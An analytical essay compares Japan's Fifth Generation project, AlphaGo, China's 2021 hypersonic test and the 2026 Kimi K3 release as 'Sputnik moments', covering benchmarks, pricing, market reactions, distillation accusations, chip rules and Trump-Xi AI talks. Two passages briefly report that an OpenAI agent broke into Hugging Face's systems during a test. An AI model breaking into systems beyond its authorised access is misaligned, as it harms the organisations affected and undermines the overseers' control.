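In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Many specialists had thought such a program was about a decade away. People who followed the field had a few weeks' notice, because DeepMind had reported in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, but Lee still expected to win easily.

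Two months after the Wuzhen match, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo had been China's Sputnik moment. Two professors who had advised the government had told the New York Times much the same in July 2017.

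AlphaGo cannot have been the whole cause of China's 2017 AI plan. The Chinese government had included AI in its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months before the match in Seoul, and it issued a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016. The Obama White House published an AI research strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners another reason to act. AlphaGo probably helped Chinese scientists get their leaders' attention, but nobody outside the government can say how much of the 2017 plan depended on it.

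This case also differs from Sputnik in what people had misjudged. Chinese leaders already knew that Western companies were ahead in AI, but AlphaGo was evidence that deep learning, the technique behind it, was more powerful than most people had thought. This was true, so the alarm in China was better founded than the American alarm over Japanese computers.

### The hypersonic test of 2021

On 27 July 2021 China sent a glider most of the way around the world on a rocket and brought it down towards a target in China. The Financial Times broke the news in October and reported that the glider had missed by about two dozen miles. The Chinese foreign ministry said the country had tested a reusable spacecraft.

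American radars mainly watch for warheads that come over the Arctic on a predictable arc. A weapon that goes into orbit can approach from the south, and a glider can turn on its way down. This combination was new and prompted General Milley's remark about a Sputnik moment. But the United States had strategic warning of both parts. China had paraded a shorter-range hypersonic missile in 2019, and the Soviet Union had deployed an orbital bombardment weapon half a century earlier.

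China's 2021 test of a hypersonic glider did little to make Americans more vulnerable, because China could already reach American cities with ordinary ICBMs. The 44 interceptors in Alaska and California were meant to stop a small attack from a country like North Korea, and a large Chinese attack would have overwhelmed them even without gliders. The Pentagon's request for hypersonic research rose from $3.8 billion for 2022 to $4.7 billion for 2023, but the budget had been growing before the test. Congress did not create anything like NASA. One likely reason is that the public couldn't see the glider for themselves. Amateurs could pick up Sputnik's signal and anyone could download DeepSeek's app, but Americans learned of the glider from anonymous officials almost three months after the test.

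### Kimi K3's scores and price

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, it was the largest open-weight model yet.

On the day of the release, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Its main evidence was that K3 had come first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena.

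Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tallied the results of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, Sol on 19, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30. On a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 57 and came third.

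R1 had cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1, but K3 cost half as much as Sol. The table uses figures that Taboga collected. Prices are per million tokens, and the fourth column gives the total cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of running the index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
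| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3 was half Sol's price per token but only 29 percent cheaper to test, because it used a lot of tokens. By another of the firm's measures, the average cost of a task, K3 was only about 10 percent cheaper, at $0.94 compared with $1.04 for Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3 was also the slowest model in the table. In a separate test of long office projects, it took about two and a half times as long per task as Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Taboga concludes that K3 was a near-frontier model "priced like one". "A fraction of the cost" was therefore a poor description of K3's price, though it had been a fair description of R1's.

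People who had followed Moonshot had less reason to be surprised, since it had already made Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025. CAISI had also noted then that a growing number of Chinese companies were near the frontier. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists ten releases after R1 that could have become another "DeepSeek moment", meaning a Chinese AI release that upsets assumptions about the American lead. Three of the ten came from Moonshot. He also quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying that K3 was "roughly where I would expect on the curve".

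### How far behind was it?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models ranged from almost nothing to about eight months. Most people estimate it by matching a Chinese model to an equally capable American one and counting the months between their release dates, so the answer depends on which test they use to match them. K3 led Arena's front-end coding ranking, which implies no gap. If K3 was level with Opus 4.8, the gap was small.

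Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took the first kind of view in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that the gap, previously six to nine months, had narrowed to perhaps three to five.

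Mowshowitz thought the gap was at least four months and probably six. His best evidence was a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. It placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic and exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. Before K3, Epoch AI had calculated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Mowshowitz also reports Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's base model was about eight months behind, though Greenblatt thought K3's other strengths made up part of the difference.

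The British and American governments tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks within a week of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the two governments' testing institutes, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models reached 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model, reached 11. The institutes also gave K3 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

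These results are strong evidence against the claim that the American lead had disappeared, but they cover only computer security. A popular theory, which Mowshowitz thought interesting, was that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable 5's answers, which gave K3 little to copy about hacking because Fable 5 refuses to help with it. If so, the lag could be larger in computer security than in other fields. Before K3, the gap in narrow security tasks had been shrinking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

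The most reasonable estimate is a gap of about six months on the broadest measure. That would put K3 about as far behind as DeepSeek was in January 2025 and slightly closer than the average Chinese model since 2023, which is hardly a break in the trend. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Why Chinese rivals lost the most

Investors took a week to react to R1 but reacted to K3 at once. The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but the heaviest losses were in different places. Taboga's figures for K3 compare closing prices on 15 and 17 July 2026.

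| Share or index | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |

R1 had made investors doubt that AI companies would need so many chips. Moonshot made no comparable claim about cheap training, so K3 gave investors less reason to sell Nvidia shares. Taboga argues that K3 was news about competition. One more company could now supply a model of this quality at the usual price, which mattered most to companies that sold little else.

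Zhipu fits this description well. Its GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it, and its shares lost a third of their value. MiniMax had the only open-weight model that accepted both images and video directly, and K3 could also handle images. Alibaba and Tencent build AI models too, but they also have shops, games, cloud computing and hundreds of millions of customers, and their shares barely moved. The fall in Zhipu's shares is evidence against the assumption of many American commentators that K3 was simply good news for Chinese AI.

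The argument works less well for American companies. Alphabet has at least as many other businesses as Alibaba, yet its shares fell more after K3 than after R1. Taboga warns that, as in January 2025, other news may be responsible. Companies were reporting earnings as usual, chip shares were already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga cites a TechTimes headline that nevertheless blamed K3 for a $3.3 trillion loss in chip stocks.

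Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted K3. Serving an open-weight model evidently still takes many chips, which is another reason to doubt that K3 was bad news for Nvidia.

### Washington accuses Moonshot

Four days after K3's release, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were trying again to restrict Chinese open-weight models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were weighing limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using the models, without an outright ban. K3 revived a proposal from 2025, when the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their technology without a licence. Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that the United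 States feared losing its technological dominance (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*; *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip that American companies may not sell to Chinese ones, and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Moonshot could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List if the theft was confirmed.

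Moonshot did not respond to reporters and, according to Taboga, has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. China's Commerce Ministry, however, called the charges baseless and accused the United States of "AI hegemony", Caixin Global reported. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers also pointed to the lack of published evidence. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's head disagreed with the White House too.

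Some distillation is likely. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot and said they concentrated on coding, software tools and long tasks, which later became K3's strengths. But the alleged distillation of Fable 5 could explain only part of K3's ability, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot had at most six or seven weeks to learn from it.

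Copying is also harder for long tasks, as Taboga explains. Suppose a model imitates a stronger one but has a small chance, ε, of departing from its example at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model trained to imitate examples has a 1 percent chance of departing from them at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10 percent in a task of ten steps and 63 percent in a task of a hundred. After a departure, the model is in a situation its examples do not cover, so it has not learned how to recover. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, exposes a model to the consequences of its own mistakes during training. K3 came second only to Fable 5 in a test of long office projects, which suggests that Moonshot did much of its own training. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise sceptical of K3, also thinks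 distillation clearly explains part of its performance but nowhere near all of it.

### The letters against a ban

American companies quickly opposed restrictions. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter that defended open-weight models and asked for targeted rules instead of sweeping ones. The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Meta and Microsoft, and 132 four days later, Caixin Global reported. A separate group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed sanctions.

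Nvidia's position was predictable because it sells chips to whoever runs the models. Google and OpenAI signed later, even though both compete with Moonshot and a ban would have removed a rival. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that open weights make security easier. He repeated his calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and asked for mandatory safety tests.

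*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary written just after the letter, argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while developers everywhere else kept using the models. It noted that Hugging Face had recently used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems during a test. The argument is strong against a ban meant to stop cyberattacks, since attackers abroad could still download K3, but weaker against a ban on government use, where the concern is that a flawed or censored model might harm its own users.

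### From a possible ban to chip rules

The White House was still considering a ban on 28 August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). The measure that followed, an American rule on renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, took effect on 19 November. It closed the route that Kratsios said Moonshot had used in Thailand. K3 was probably one reason for the rule, along with older suspicions about this loophole and a separate scandal involving Nvidia.

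The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an early indication of the effects. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, had missed its November date for a model of about three trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation and thought the chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

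The sources were anonymous and may have had reasons to exaggerate the damage. But if they are right, Moonshot depended heavily on foreign data centres, whether or not it broke any rule. The same week, Zhipu released a much smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it said performed as well as models three or four times its size. Chinese companies may therefore respond to the shortage as DeepSeek did, by making better use of the chips they have.

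### Did K3 lead to the talks between Trump and Xi?

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits that autumn. After three days of meetings in Washington in September, their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, they met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

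There is little sign that K3 led to these agreements. The commentary on the "Sputnik moment for open AI" warned in July that a crackdown would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing, so the talks had begun before Washington settled on a response. The principle of human control dates back to at least November 2024, before R1, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. An incident channel also makes more sense as a response to AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers, as OpenAI's had that summer, than to a competitor's new model.

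K3 may have affected the talks indirectly, by making Chinese AI harder to dismiss. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and reports that he called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### The four cases compared

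| Case | Who had warning? | What did it show? | What did people infer? | What followed? | What does not fit the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1981–92 | Everyone, since Japan announced it | Ambition and money, but no new capability | Japan would take the lead in computing | The Strategic Computing Initiative, about $1 billion | The rival had achieved nothing yet, and its project fell short |
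| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | Readers of DeepMind's January 2016 results | Deep learning could master Go | AI would matter far beyond games | China's 2017 plan, partly under way before | The inference was right, and China already knew it was behind |
| Hypersonic test, 2021 | Defence specialists, in general terms | A glider could fly most of the way around the world | American defences were out of date | Somewhat more money for existing research | The public hardly reacted, and the nuclear balance barely changed |
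| Kimi K3, 2026 | People following Chinese laboratories | China had another strong model, at near-American prices | The American lead had gone | Accusations, a possible ban, then tighter chip rules | Chinese rivals lost most, and much of American industry opposed a ban |
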